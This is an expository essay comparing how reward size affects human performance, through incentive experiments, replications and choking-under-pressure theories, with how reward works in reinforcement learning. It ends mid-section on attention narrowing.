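# When larger rewards degrade performance, and what that implies for reward design

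## What reward size means for a paid person and for a trained system

An incentive is a reward promised in advance for a result. In some experiments, larger incentives have led to worse results, contrary to what most people expect. In *Large stakes and big mistakes*, Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues (2009) paid people in the United States and India according to their scores on various tasks. They found that very large payments, in one comparison ten times the smaller ones, mostly lowered the scores.

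Engineers who train AI systems also use the word "reward", for the number a training program assigns to something the system has just done. A trained system might perform worse as its rewards grow, as some people do. If it does, the cause might be the same as in people or quite different. To find out whether this happens and why, we need to know what a reward is in each case and what exactly has become larger.

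### What pay usually does to output

Despite the findings of harm, there is a good deal of evidence that paying for results works. *Do Women Respond Less to Performance Pay?*, by Bandiera, Fischer and colleagues, pooled 17 experiments with 8,791 participants, whose tasks ranged from picking fruit and delivering parcels by bicycle to moving sliders on a screen. Stronger incentives raised output by an average of 0.36 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.19 to 0.53. A standard deviation measures how much people doing the same task differ from one another. If performance follows a bell curve, a gain of 0.36 lifts a middling performer to about the 64th percentile of the group without the stronger incentive. Women and men responded about equally.

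The effect varied a lot in size between experiments but seldom in direction. The statistical model predicts that if someone reran all 17 experiments, output would show a significant fall in fewer than 1% of cases and a significant rise in 53%.

This evidence is strong for ordinary incentives but rather weak for enormous ones. Some of the experiments introduced performance pay where there had been none, others raised an existing rate or prize, and four increased monitoring. The model also marks the stronger scheme in each experiment only as on or off, so it would not show output rising with moderate pay and then falling with very high pay. The pool even includes two experiments by Kathrin Pokorny, whose work *The roles of selection and practice in mitigating negative responses to high-powered incentives* (Macera, 2025) cites as a case of a low reward producing better performance than a high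 one.

The best-known figure from a real workplace is larger. Lazear (2000), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, found that output per worker rose by 44% when Safelite, an American company that replaces car windshields, moved its installers from hourly wages to piece rates (payment per unit of work). Estimates differ on how much of that gain came from people working harder. Hoffman and Stanton (2025), in *People, Practices, and Productivity*, describe three ways incentives can raise productivity: workers put in more effort, they learn faster, and better workers join while weaker ones leave, which economists call sorting. They attribute the Safelite gain largely to sorting. Lazear (1996), in a working paper also called *Performance Pay and Productivity*, had estimated a total gain of 36% and attributed more than half of it to the average worker producing more. Lazear and Shaw (2007), in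 *Personnel Economics*, later split the gain about evenly between that effect and sorting.

An even split between sorting and effort attributes a little over 20% to effort. Lazear and Shaw report a similar gain, around 20%, from Bruce Shearer's experiment at a tree-planting firm, where sorting could play no part because the experimenter set the pay scheme. Piece rates therefore seem to have raised the same person's output by about 20% in these two manual jobs. The sorting gain benefits the firm, but it has no bearing on whether a given person does better or worse for a larger reward.

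Laboratory studies of judgement and decisions have found weaker effects of pay. Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth reviewed 74 experiments in 1999 and found that the most common result of higher pay was no change in average performance. Performance tended to improve in tasks where trying harder helps. They added that "no replicated study has made rationality violations disappear purely by raising incentives," a line that Enke, Gneezy and colleagues quote in *Cognitive Biases*.

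### From reward to effort, and from effort to performance

The idea that more reward brings better results assumes both that a larger reward makes people try harder and that trying harder makes them do better. Effort is what someone puts into a task, performance is the quality or quantity of what they produce, and either can fall without the other.

A little notation makes the possibilities plain. Let *r* be the size of the reward, *e*(*r*) the effort it calls forth, and *P* = *f*(*e*(*r*), *r*) the resulting performance. The reward appears twice because high stakes might alter how well a given amount of effort works. A small increase in the reward then changes performance by

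*dP/dr* = (∂*f*/∂*e*) × (*de/dr*) + ∂*f*/∂*r*

The product is the usual effect of a reward, the change in effort multiplied by how much a unit of effort improves performance. If either factor is zero, the product is zero. If extra pay reduces effort on a task where effort helps, the product is negative. The last term covers people who try as hard as ever, or harder, but perform worse because of the stakes themselves, which psychologists call choking under pressure. Hoffman and Stanton organise their review around a simpler equation, in which output is technology times ability times effort, so more effort always produces more output. That equation fits installing windshields better than solving puzzles.

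Enke and colleagues measured effort and performance separately. They gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems that people tend to get wrong in predictable ways. In one, the task is to estimate the chance that a woman has breast cancer after a positive mammogram, when 1% of the women screened have the disease and the test detects 80% of cases but wrongly flags 9.6% of healthy women. The answer is about 7.8%, but most people guess far higher because they neglect how rare the disease is.

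Each student first worked on one kind of problem for no bonus. The researchers then randomly offered them a maximum bonus of either $1.30, about the usual laboratory rate, or $130, more than a typical month's income for these students, for work on a second kind. Response times, the researchers' measure of effort, were nearly identical with no bonus and with the $1.30 maximum. Raising the maximum to $130 increased them by about 40%.

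In five of the six tasks, the researchers could not distinguish the error rate under the huge bonus from the rate under the standard one, and between 40% and 90% of answers were still wrong. Only scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test improved, by about 0.2 standard deviations. Its short problems each have a tempting wrong answer, so one might expect slowing down to help. For the other problems, many students probably didn't know the method, and thinking for another minute would not have helped. The 68 economists and students whom the team had asked for forecasts expected performance to improve by an average of 25% at each of the two steps up in pay.

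The standard bonus did not increase effort over no bonus. The huge bonus increased effort over the standard one, but the extra effort did not improve performance. The evidence for the second result is better, because students received the huge offer at random, whereas they always did the unpaid problems first. Neither increase in pay made anyone do worse. But the experiment shows why explaining a drop in scores requires a separate measure of effort. If scores drop after a bonus goes up, people may have stopped caring about the task, or they may have cared so much that they fumbled it.

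### How reinforcement learning uses a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the results, and adjusting it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The rule the system uses to choose its actions is called its policy. The policy is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, the policy assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and one can treat a whole answer as a single action.

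A round of training goes roughly like this. The policy produces an answer by drawing from its probabilities. A scoring procedure gives the answer a reward. The training program subtracts a reference level, the baseline, which is often the average reward of several answers to the same question. What remains is the advantage. The program then changes the parameters by a step, the gradient update, which in its simplest form is

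Δθ = α × (*r* − *b*) × ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)

Here θ stands for the parameters, *r* for the reward and *b* for the baseline. The last factor is the gradient, the direction in which to move the parameters to make the action *a* more probable in the situation *s*. The engineer chooses a small learning rate α to keep steps short. The policy becomes more likely to repeat the action if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A larger advantage in either direction makes the step longer.

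The effect of a reward depends on the baseline. If an answer scores 0.8 and the average is 0.5, its advantage is +0.3 and it becomes more likely. If the average is 0.9, its advantage is −0.1 and it becomes less likely.

The source of the reward depends on the task. For a mathematics problem, a program can check the result and return 1 or 0. Developers can't check the helpfulness of advice this way, so they often train a second neural network, called a reward model, to imitate human judgements. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one in each pair. The developers then adjust the reward model until the gap between its scores for two answers matches how often people prefer one to the other. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)), where *r*A and *r*B are the two scores. A one-point gap corresponds to a 73% chance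 that people prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a two-point gap to an 88% chance. Adding a thousand points to every score would not change these probabilities. The scores are only a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants.

### A promise and an update

When Jeffrey Immelt became chief executive of General Electric in 2001, his base pay rose from $1 million to $2.75 million. Lazear and Shaw use his promotion to explain tournament theory, which holds that a high salary at the top mainly motivates the people below who are competing for it. If the theory is right, the salary also influenced the work of Bob Nardelli and Jim McNerney, two other executives who competed for the job and lost.

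The update formula uses the reward only after the act, to calculate a change to the policy. Suppose an engineer raises the reward for some outcome from one to a million. If the policy never produces that outcome in training, the increase has no effect. If it does, the larger reward cannot improve the attempt that produced the outcome, but it can affect later attempts by changing the policy.

The main reason to be careful about applying findings from people to machines is that reward size affects them in different ways. Someone who chokes over a large bonus does so before being paid, because of what they expect to win or lose. A training update contains no such expectation, so it cannot cause choking in that way. But one oversized update may overwrite things the policy did well, which a bonus payment does not do to an employee's skills.

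Paid people and trained systems can both learn from past rewards and respond to the prospect of future ones, so the contrast between them is only partial. A salesman who earned a commission with a certain pitch, for example, will probably use it again. A trained system can respond to a prospect if it has come to represent one. Some systems are designed to predict the reward of several courses of action and choose among them. A language model might respond to a prospective reward because a user promises one in the prompt, or because training has left it with some representation of how its answers will be scored. Experiments are needed to show whether language models behave this way, because the fact that they were trained with rewards does not settle the question.

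### Four changes that people call "a larger reward"

A "larger" reward can mean different changes, even when it is clear what the reward does. Suppose a policy gives wrong, partly right and right answers equally often, and the baseline is the average reward. The update uses only the advantages, and the table shows how various reward schemes affect them.

| Scheme | Rewards (wrong, partly right, right) | Baseline | Advantages |
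|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Paying something instead of nothing | 0, 1, 2 | 1 | −1, 0, +1 |
| Raising the amount by 3 for every answer | 3, 4, 5 | 4 | −1, 0, +1 |
| Widening the gap between good and bad | 0, 1, 5 | 2 | −2, −1, +3 |
| Multiplying every reward by 10 | 0, 10, 20 | 10 | −10, 0, +10 |

This kind of learning needs some reward rather than none, because without differences in reward there are no advantages and no updates. Safelite's change introduced such differences, since an hourly wage had paid an installer the same for any output above the required minimum. But introducing payment can also change what a task means to a person, and an interesting hobby may start to look like a job.

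A pure increase in reward adds the same amount whatever the result. In a trained system, the baseline rises by that amount and cancels it, unless the system collects reward at every step and can influence how many steps it takes. In that case, the extra reward per step gives it more incentive to prolong the task. An employee who gets an unconditional raise has no new financial reason to do any particular piece of work better, but may feel grateful or decide to work fewer hours.

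Tournament theory recommends a wider gap between the rewards for good and bad results. Lazear and Shaw give the example of a tennis match in which winner and loser take home the same prize. Most players would still like to win, but they will practise harder if the winner's prize is much bigger. They also warn that very wide gaps create exhausting workplaces, for which firms have to pay extra, and give colleagues a reason to sabotage one another. In the training example, the wider gap lengthens the steps and also changes how the update treats the partly right answer. That answer used to be neutral, but now the update pushes the policy away from it, although its own reward has not changed.

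Multiplying every reward by ten keeps their order and relative spacing, so the policy with the highest average reward stays the same. Only the training steps grow, by a factor of ten under the simple formula. For people, the effect depends on whether the larger reward buys more. Quoting a bonus in cents instead of dollars multiplies the number by a hundred without changing its value. In Nairobi, a factor of a hundred turned pocket money into a month's income. Rewards in training buy nothing, so their scale matters only relative to other quantities in the procedure, such as the learning rate and the KL penalty, which many language-model developers apply when the policy moves away from its starting point. If rewards grow tenfold and the penalty doesn't change, its relative weight falls to a tenth of what it was. Some training procedures divide the advantages by their own spread, which cancels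 the multiplication.

A tenfold bonus in a laboratory usually makes several of these changes at once. Because failure still pays nothing, the bonus multiplies the whole payment schedule by ten, which raises the amount on offer and widens the gap between success and failure. An engineer training a system can make each change separately.

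## Experiments in which very high stakes lowered performance, and attempts to repeat them

The idea that very large rewards make people perform worse comes in large part from *Large stakes and big mistakes*, which Ariely and colleagues circulated as a working paper in 2005 and published in 2009. The working paper reports three experiments. The experiments in India and at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) varied the size of a payment, while the one in Chicago added an audience instead of extra money.

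### Six games in rural India

Late in 2002, local research assistants who did not know the hypothesis ran the first experiment with 87 residents of a rural town in India. The participants had 5.6 years of education on average, and a quarter had none. About half owned a television and nobody owned a car. Working there let the researchers use a fairly modest budget to offer sums that mattered a great deal to the participants.

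Each person played six games in random order, with no other participants present. The researchers randomly assigned people to groups that could earn up to 4, 40 or 400 rupees per game. Someone in the top group who earned the maximum in every game would have received 2,400 rupees. That was nearly five months of average spending per person in rural India, which was 495 rupees a month.

Three of the games relied on motor skill. Players tilted a box to steer a steel ball past holes (Labyrinth), threw tennis balls at a Velcro target (Dart Ball), or spread two rods apart to drop a ball into the furthest slot (Roll-Up). Two called for concentration. Players repeated a sequence of coloured lights (Simon) or recalled the last three digits of a list that stopped without warning. The last game, Packing Quarters, tested creativity. Players had to fit nine quarter-circles into a frame that holds all nine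 in only one kind of arrangement.

Pay depended on reaching fixed performance levels. In Simon, repeating a sequence of six lights at least once in ten tries counted as "good" and earned half the maximum. Repeating eight counted as "very good" and earned all of it. Players who never reached six earned nothing.

| Average over the six games | Up to 4 rupees | Up to 40 rupees | Up to 400 rupees |
|---|---|---|---|
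| Reached at least "good" | 45% | 51% | 33% |
| Reached "very good" | 25.6% | 22.2% | 6.3% |
| Share of possible pay earned | 35.4% | 36.7% | 19.5% |

Raising the maximum from 4 to 40 rupees did not significantly change the share of "very good" games or the share of pay earned. Performance fell when the maximum rose to 400. The 29 people in the top group played at the "very good" level in 11 of their 174 games, compared with 43 of 168 for the 28 people in the bottom group. On both measures, the p-value for the differences among the groups was below 0.001. (A p-value is the probability of differences at least this large if pay had no effect.) Despite playing worse, the top group earned the most, about 470 rupees each compared with 90 in the middle group.

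The apparent size of the drop depends on the measure, because cut-offs can magnify small changes. Between the lowest and highest pay, the share of "very good" games fell by three-quarters, but the share that were at least "good" fell by little more than a quarter. In the digit game, the average number of lists people got right fell from 4.9 on the lowest pay to 4.6 on the highest. That gap is tiny given that individual scores typically varied by about 2.5, yet the share of "very good" players fell from 43% to 21%. Raw scores fell more clearly in Simon, from 6.5 lights to 5.2.

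The evidence for a fall in performance is stronger across all six games together than for any single game. On the earnings measure, the highest-paid group did significantly worse than the other two combined in Simon, Labyrinth and Packing Quarters, but not in the other three games. In Dart Ball it earned a slightly larger share than the lowest-paid group. With about 30 people per group, however, a real effect in a single game could easily go undetected, and the researchers found no significant difference between games in the effect of pay. They had expected extra motivation to help with the concentration games, and were surprised that it didn't.

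The experiment did not measure effort separately, so explanations other than choking are possible. Someone who had already won 200 rupees for merely good play may have felt rich enough to ease off. Some villagers may also have doubted that strangers would pay so much for a game.

### Adding and key-pressing at MIT

The second experiment better separated effort from performance. It tested 24 MIT undergraduates toward the end of a semester, when students tend to be short of cash. In the adding task, students had four minutes to work through up to 20 grids of 12 numbers, finding the two numbers in each grid that sum to 10. In the key-pressing task, they alternated between two keys as many times as they could in four minutes. Everyone did both tasks first without pay, to get used to them, and then again at each of two pay levels.

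At the lower reward level, participants earned nothing for nine or fewer correct grids, $15 for the tenth, and $1.50 for each further grid, up to $30. The higher level multiplied these payments by ten, so the tenth grid alone was worth $150 and a perfect round $300. The key-pressing task used the same payment scale, starting at 600 alternations.

With more money at stake, the students pressed the keys faster but earned a smaller share of the possible pay for adding. Their faster key-pressing is good evidence that the larger payment made them try harder. If they tried harder at adding too, the stakes must have made their effort less effective. Choking explains these results better than low motivation does. Half the students were offered the high pay first and half the low pay first, and the order made no significant difference.

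The researchers seem to have analyzed 96 scores from 24 students as if they had come from 96 people. They used F tests, which compare the variation that pay accounts for with the variation left over. The reliability of such a test depends partly on its error degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of information about the leftover variation. For 24 people split into two orders, the usual analysis would have 22, but the working paper gives 91. Each student produced four paid scores, which makes 96, and subtracting five for a model with an overall average, pay, task, order and the interaction of pay with task leaves 91.

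Correcting this might not change the conclusion. For the share of pay earned in adding, the reported result is F = 6.28 with p = 0.014, and the same F with 22 degrees of freedom gives p = 0.02. For the share of students who reached ten grids, p would rise from 0.056 to about 0.065. The F values would also change, because a proper analysis compares each student with himself or herself, and that could make the evidence stronger or weaker. The key-pressing result, with F values of 18 and 25, is much further above the threshold for significance.

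Holst-Hansen and Bergenholtz (2020), in *Does the size of rewards influence performance in cognitively demanding tasks?*, obtained the original data and ran a simpler regression on the number of grids solved. They found that people solved more grids when the pay was lower, with an effect size of 0.351. If that is a correlation across all 48 adding scores, it corresponds to a p-value of about 0.015, although this calculation also ignores the pairing of scores. The fall in performance at higher pay therefore does not depend entirely on measuring performance by money earned. The 2009 article by Ariely and colleagues kept the conclusion that very high rewards had harmed performance, "with some important exceptions".

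A sample of 24 is small, and the pay scheme made the result more sensitive to small changes in performance. A student who solved nine grids instead of ten lost half of the possible pay, which alone would have lowered the group's average share by two percentage points.

In the third experiment, 39 students at the University of Chicago solved anagrams in sets of three, sometimes privately and sometimes standing in front of the others. They solved 1.16 per set in private and 0.67 in public (p = 0.003), with no difference between men and women. An audience can evidently hurt performance a good deal, but each correct anagram earned 33 cents in both settings, so the result doesn't directly show how the size of a payment affects performance. Ariely and colleagues still counted it among the eight of nine tasks in which higher incentives led to worse performance.

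### The adding task with larger samples

Three later experiments reused the adding task. *Advanced Counter-Biasing* (Carpenter and Benscheidt, 2019) tested students at Middlebury College in Vermont. *The roles of selection and practice in mitigating negative responses to high-powered incentives* (Macera, 2025) recruited students from three universities in Chile. Holst-Hansen and Bergenholtz ran the third experiment at Aarhus University in Denmark. None is an exact repetition, and the table shows the main differences. The Chilean column covers only the baseline group, who signed up without knowing what the task would be and had only a short unpaid round beforehand.

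| | MIT | Middlebury | Chile | Aarhus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 24 | 199 | 144 | 149 |
| Low and high pay for ten grids | $15, $150 | $5, $50 | $13.30, $133 | 20, 100 kroner |
| Pay for each further grid | $1.50, $15 | None | $1.60, $16 | 2, 10 kroner |
| Pay for fewer than ten grids | None | None | None | 2, 10 kroner per grid |
| Time per round | 4 minutes | 4 minutes | 4 minutes | 10 minutes |
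| Same person at both pay levels | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Effect of higher pay on the average | Smaller share of pay earned | Rise from 7.48 to 8.16 grids | Fall from 6.18 to 5.82 grids, not significant | No significant effect, adding and anagrams combined |

Average performance rose by 9% at Middlebury (p = 0.01), contrary to the MIT result. Carpenter and Benscheidt used a larger sample because the MIT one was small. However, about half of their students knew they would have to wait two months for anything they won in the high-pay round, a delay added to reduce pressure. The average for the whole sample may therefore hide some harm from a large immediate payment. Their students also had no running count of correct answers, unlike the MIT students, and such a count may add to the tension as someone approaches the tenth grid.

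Carpenter and Benscheidt write that all the MIT students worked for low pay first, but according to the 2005 paper, half started with high pay. This discrepancy matters less than it might seem, because practice should have improved scores in a final high-pay round, though tiredness could have lowered them. At Middlebury, the researchers randomised the order by session.

Macera's pay scheme was the closest to the original. Its maximum of about $300 was roughly what a research assistant at the universities would earn in a 45-hour month. Performance fell by an average of 0.36 grids, or 6% (p = 0.18). The 95% interval runs from a loss of about 0.9 grids to a gain of about 0.2, so the experiment neither confirms the MIT finding nor rules out a moderate fall. The estimate was negative in all three periods of data collection, which is a reason not to treat the result as proof of no effect.

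Macera counted grids solved instead of the share of pay earned. Only 16% of the baseline group reached ten grids for low pay and 12.5% for high pay, so the share of pay would have depended on a few people. Carpenter and Benscheidt put the MIT students' average share of the high pay at 43%, and since nobody earned anything below ten grids, at least 43% of them must have reached ten. These students were much better at the task than Macera's baseline group, but high pay evidently still lowered their performance.

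Choosing the task might change how people respond to higher pay. Macera recruited another 84 students with a flyer that asked "Are you fast at adding up numbers?" and described the task to them before they enrolled. Their average rose from 7.43 grids to 8.30 with the higher pay, a gain of 12%. A further 65 students came from the same pool as the baseline group but could first practise for up to 20 minutes, and did so for about 12 minutes on average. Their average rose from 6.26 grids to 6.79 with the higher pay, a gain of 9%. Both groups' responses differed significantly from the baseline group's.

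The practice result is easier to interpret because Macera randomly chose who would practise, although the first and largest session did not include this treatment. People who answered the maths flyer may have differed from the others in many ways, which makes the cause harder to identify. This is not a defect if the aim is to learn about employees, who also choose their jobs. Exploratory measurements suggest that the two groups improved differently. Under high pay, those who had practised solved their first grids faster, while those who had chosen the task kept working closer to the end of the four minutes.

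Holst-Hansen and Bergenholtz registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, so they could not pick a favourable measure after seeing the data. They raised pay fivefold and found no significant effect on performance or on how much effort people said they had made. They give 0.161 as the smallest correlation their sample could identify, but that is the smallest observed correlation that would count as significant with 149 people. A true correlation of that size would reach significance only about half the time. One as large as the 0.351 they calculated for MIT would do so about 99% of the time, or somewhat less often because they assigned pay to whole sessions instead of individuals.

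The Aarhus experiment is therefore a good test for a large effect, but it did not test an enormous reward. Its highest earner received 470 kroner, about 63 euros, for forty minutes' work. That is good pay for a Danish student, but far less than a student spends in a month.

### Other tasks and other sizes of reward

The experiment most comparable to the Indian study in the size of its stakes was run in Nairobi by Enke and colleagues, including Uri Gneezy, who had also worked on the Indian study. As the previous section described, a hundredfold increase in the bonus made students spend longer on reasoning problems but rarely improved their answers. Those problems had nothing in common with Labyrinth or Dart Ball, so the experiment tests the same idea without repeating the original. Pooled over five of the six tasks, the share of correct answers was 3.7 percentage points higher under the huge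 bonus, with a 95% interval from about zero to eight points, so a sizeable average fall is very unlikely.

Some of the problems were so hard that scores had little room to fall, but scores could have fallen on a puzzle in which students had to decide which drinkers' ages and which customers' drinks to check to enforce a minimum drinking age. About 59% solved it for the standard bonus and 62% for the huge one. The researchers also did more than earlier researchers in India to establish that participants believed the bonus was real. They stressed that the laboratory never deceives participants, and about two-thirds of the students later remembered the exact size of the bonus.

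The Nairobi students had plenty of time, whereas the MIT students had four minutes a round. If high stakes make people slower and more careful, a time limit could lower their scores. *High stakes slow responding, but do not help overcome Pavlovian biases* reports, as the title indicates, that higher stakes made people respond more slowly without helping them resist the automatic pull toward acting when they might be rewarded and holding back when they might be punished. But slowness probably does not explain the whole Indian result, since most of those games limited the number of attempts and not the total time. Macera's baseline students took about 33 seconds on each of their first three grids for low pay, and high pay did not significantly change that.

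A reward can be increased many times over and still be small. Holst-Hansen and Bergenholtz mention an experiment by Miller and Estes in which a fiftyfold increase in the rate, from 1 cent to 50 cents, did not improve performance. They also cite Mason and Watts, who increased pay tenfold on an online platform and found no significant effect on the quality of answers.

The same review includes a study in which higher pay lowered performance even at ordinary rates. Kathrin Pokorny gave people in Germany a test resembling an IQ test, and those earning 1 cent per answer did better than those earning 50 cents. Gneezy and Rustichini had used the same test in Israel, where people on the two highest rates did best. Life-changing sums can hardly explain Pokorny's result, and the contrast with Israel shows how much these findings vary even when the task stays the same. Holst-Hansen and Bergenholtz suspect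 publication bias, meaning that researchers and journals publish striking results more readily than findings of no effect.

Choking has also been hard to produce artificially. In two self-administered online experiments, novices trained in modular arithmetic (sums that use only remainders) or golf putting, then performed with both monetary rewards and a mock recording. Neither experiment produced the expected drop in performance. A camera on a home computer may not be very frightening, so this is weaker evidence against choking than a null result with a month's income at stake.

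*Evidence for the Beneficial Effect of Reward on Working Memory*, a meta-analysis that pools the results of many experiments, suggests that rewards generally improve people's ability to hold and use information for a short time, as they do in mental arithmetic. But rewards could help on average and still do harm when they are very large.

The evidence does not support the claim that very large payments generally make people worse at mental work. Larger experiments with the adding task have not reproduced the average fall at MIT, though the Chilean estimate is in the same direction. The Nairobi experiment found no average harm from a far bigger increase in stakes. The fall in India is harder to dismiss, because it was large and the analysis counted people correctly. But it is also the least tested result, since none of the later experiments used those games with people of similar income and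 schooling. The most defensible conclusion is that enormous stakes lowered one group's performance at a set of largely unfamiliar games, and that nobody yet knows how far this effect extends.

### Why a steady average can hide people who do worse

An average can stay the same because nobody reacts to the reward, or because some people improve and others get worse. In Macera's baseline group, 50% of the students solved fewer grids when pay went up, 40% solved more, and the rest solved the same number. Those who did worse solved 2.9 fewer grids on average, and those who did better solved 2.7 more.

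In Carpenter and Benscheidt's experiment at Middlebury, 42% of students did worse for high pay, even though the average rose. Among those who expected their winnings at once, 49% did worse. By a stricter definition, which counted only students who reached ten grids for low pay but not for high pay, 16% of all the students choked. Carpenter and Benscheidt regard their results as broadly replicating the MIT experiment, in which 71% of students earned a smaller share of the high pay than of the low pay.

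These percentages are a poor measure of how many people choke. Anyone who does a task twice will usually score a little higher one time than the other. If pay had no effect on anybody, nearly half the people would still do worse in the high-pay round. In symbols, the change in a person's score is

*D* = *b* + (*u*H − *u*L)

where *b* is that person's real response to the higher pay, and *u*H and *u*L are the luck in the high-pay and low-pay rounds. A negative *D* does not show that *b* is negative.

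In Macera's data, the percentages of people who did worse, better or the same add almost nothing to what the average and the spread already imply. The standard error of 0.266 for 144 people implies that individual changes had a standard deviation of about 3.2 grids. If the changes followed a bell curve with that spread, centred on the average fall of 0.36 grids, then after rounding to whole grids 48% of people would do worse, 39% better and 12% the same. The actual figures were 50%, 40% and 10%.

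Luck could account for a spread of this size. The computer placed the two correct numbers at random in each grid, so some grids took much longer to search than others. As a rough benchmark, if everyone solved grids at random moments, at a steady average rate of six per round, the difference between a person's two rounds would have a standard deviation of about 3.5. People may still have responded differently from one another, but two rounds per person are too few to distinguish those who choke from those who had an unlucky round. That would require several rounds per person at each level of pay.

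Some of the evidence does suggest that real individual differences exist. Carpenter and Benscheidt began with a simple model in which a person's chance of success is

*s* = *e* / (*e* + μ + *pV*)

Here *e* is effort, μ is luck, *V* is the value of the prize and *p* is the person's sensitivity to pressure. When *p* = 0, the prize affects success only through effort, but when *p* is high, a bigger prize also makes any given amount of effort less effective. Delaying the prize makes it feel smaller, especially to impatient people, which should relieve the pressure on them without reducing the payment.

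The researchers therefore randomly chose who would receive any high-pay winnings immediately and who would wait two months. The share of students who did worse for high pay was about 14 percentage points lower with the delay (p = 0.05). Students who had to wait earned 45% of the money on offer, compared with 31% for the others (p = 0.01). If pay worked only by encouraging effort, the students who had to wait should have done worse, since a prize two months away should motivate people less. The delay also reduced choking by the stricter definition, but that result was not significant once the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups.

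Of the students who were paid immediately, 59% did the low-stakes round first, compared with 46% of those who had to wait for payment. This difference would have given the immediately paid group more practice before the high-pay round, so it cannot easily explain why that group did worse in it.

The benefit came almost entirely from present-biased students, who give extra weight to rewards they can have right now. They made up 41% of the sample, according to a survey. The delay reduced the share doing worse by 39 percentage points more among them than among the rest. A generally high discount rate, or steady preference for sooner over later, did not predict who would benefit. Both count simply as impatience in the model, so this difference was not among its predictions. The 199 participants were divided by treatment and then by survey answers, so the groups were small, and another experiment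 should confirm the pattern before anyone relies on it.

The Nairobi data offer less support for lasting differences between people. Enke and colleagues tested whether responses to the huge bonus varied with university grades, income or intelligence test scores, and found no robust differences. Employers may therefore be unable to tell from a CV who, if anyone, is vulnerable to high stakes.

Macera came closest to testing the same people again. Eighty of the baseline students repeated the experiment after having six days in which they could practise online, this time knowing how much money would be at stake. Among those who had done worse for high pay the first time, the difference between high-pay and low-pay scores improved by 2.17 grids. Some improvement was to be expected, because a group picked for a bad result usually includes people who were merely unlucky. Those who had done better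 for high pay the first time should likewise have lost much of their advantage, although practice might have offset part of the loss. Their advantage shrank only slightly, and the change was not significant. This is some evidence that the people who gained from high stakes did so for lasting reasons, but weaker evidence that the others had truly choked.

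## How pressure disrupts skilled and thoughtful work

The experiments with large payments do not show how a reward could make someone perform worse while trying as hard as ever. Psychologists have proposed several explanations. Two of the main ones are that pressure makes people pay too much attention to what they are doing, and that it makes them pay too little. The explanations imply that different tasks should suffer, so experiments can test them against each other.

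### Too much attention to a practised movement

With practice, a skill such as putting a golf ball changes from a string of deliberate steps into a routine that needs little thought. In 1984, Roy Baumeister proposed that pressure disrupts this routine by making people watch it consciously. In three of his six experiments, people performed worse when they paid more attention to how they were performing. In the other three, people performed worse under pressure from an implied competition, a cash incentive or an audience. Performance fell more among people who were not usually self-conscious, perhaps because they were less used to watching themselves.

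Psychologists call this explicit monitoring. If it explains why people fail under pressure, practice should, surprisingly, make them more vulnerable, because a beginner has no routine to disrupt. People should also be able to get used to self-consciousness. Beilock's (2003) dissertation, *When Performance Fails*, describes how she and Thomas Carr tested both ideas with golf putting. In one experiment, which Scientific American reported at the time, 54 novices practised until they putted well. Some practised normally, some while listening for a target word in a recorded list, and some in front of a video camera, believing that experts would study the film. Beilock and Carr then offered everyone money for putting well. The first two groups putted worse than just before the offer, while the filmed group putted slightly better. If pressure spoiled putting by distracting people, practice with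 a distraction should have protected them, but it didn't.

In a second experiment, pressure improved people's putting early in practice and worsened it later. Other researchers found that golfers under pressure putted better when they counted backward from 100, which presumably left them less attention for their own movements.

There is also some direct evidence of where attention goes under pressure. *Choking Under Pressure* (DeCaro, Thomas and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment by Rob Gray with expert baseball players in a batting simulator. Under pressure, the players made more batting errors but became better at judging whether the bat was moving up or down when a tone sounded.

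Explicit monitoring doesn't explain the results from India very well. The villagers were playing largely unfamiliar games, so they had no well-practiced routine to disrupt, yet the highest-paid group did significantly worse at steering a ball through Labyrinth.

### Worry and working memory

People can keep only a little information in mind at once. According to distraction theories, worrying about losing a bonus takes up some of this working memory and leaves less for the task. If this is right, pressure should harm performance on tasks that require holding and manipulating information, and practice should protect people once they can recall the answers instead of working them out.

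Beilock's dissertation reports four experiments with modular arithmetic that fit this account. Pressure hurt performance only on the hardest problems, which involved subtracting two-digit numbers and borrowing, and only when students had not practised them much. In the last experiment, students practised some problems once or twice and others 50 times before a high-pressure test. Pressure did not hurt performance on the heavily practised problems, even the difficult ones. Practice had the opposite effect on putting. The online experiments described earlier found no drop in performance on either kind of task.

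In *When High-Powered People Fail* (2005), Beilock and Carr found that pressure harmed only people with a large working memory, and only on the most demanding problems. They argued that these people normally rely on their working memory and lose their advantage when worry uses it up. High scorers also have more room for their scores to drop, which could produce some of the same pattern. Intelligence test scores did not reliably predict how people in Nairobi responded to the huge bonus.

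DeCaro and colleagues suggested that each theory is right about a different kind of pressure. They had 130 students learn to sort pictures of coloured symbols into two categories. In one version, a single feature decided the category, so students could find the rule by testing guesses such as "red means A". In the other, the category depended on a combination of three features that is very hard to put into words and that people usually learn by feel. After a first round without pressure, the researchers told some students that a 20% improvement would earn them and a partner $10 each. They filmed others and told them that students and professors would watch the recording.

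The bonus slowed learning of only the simple rule, while filming slowed learning of only the complicated combination. Both groups reported about the same amount of pressure, so the kind of pressure seems to have mattered more than how strong it felt. The overall pattern is statistically significant (p of about 0.01), but the evidence for each effect alone is weaker. Based on the reported averages and standard errors, the bonus group on the simple rule and the filmed group on the combination each differed from the control group by less than two standard errors.

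A bonus can evidently make people worry about the result or fuss over their technique, and it is hard to predict which. Beilock and Carr's golfers and Baumeister's participants both choked when offered cash, even though they were using physical skills that distraction should not impair. Distraction seems a better explanation for poor performance on the MIT adding task, which required students to keep numbers in mind while searching for a match.

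### Narrowed attention and the Yerkes-Dodson law

Strong emotion may also narrow attention. *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing* (Diamond, Campbell and colleagues, 2007) traces this idea to J. A. Easterbrook, who argued that emotional people take in fewer cues, meaning pieces of information that might guide what they do. This should help with a simple task, because they ignore what doesn't matter, but hurt when the task requires noticing many things at once. Performance should suffer most on insight problems, since solving one usually depends on noticing a possibility that seemed irrelevant.

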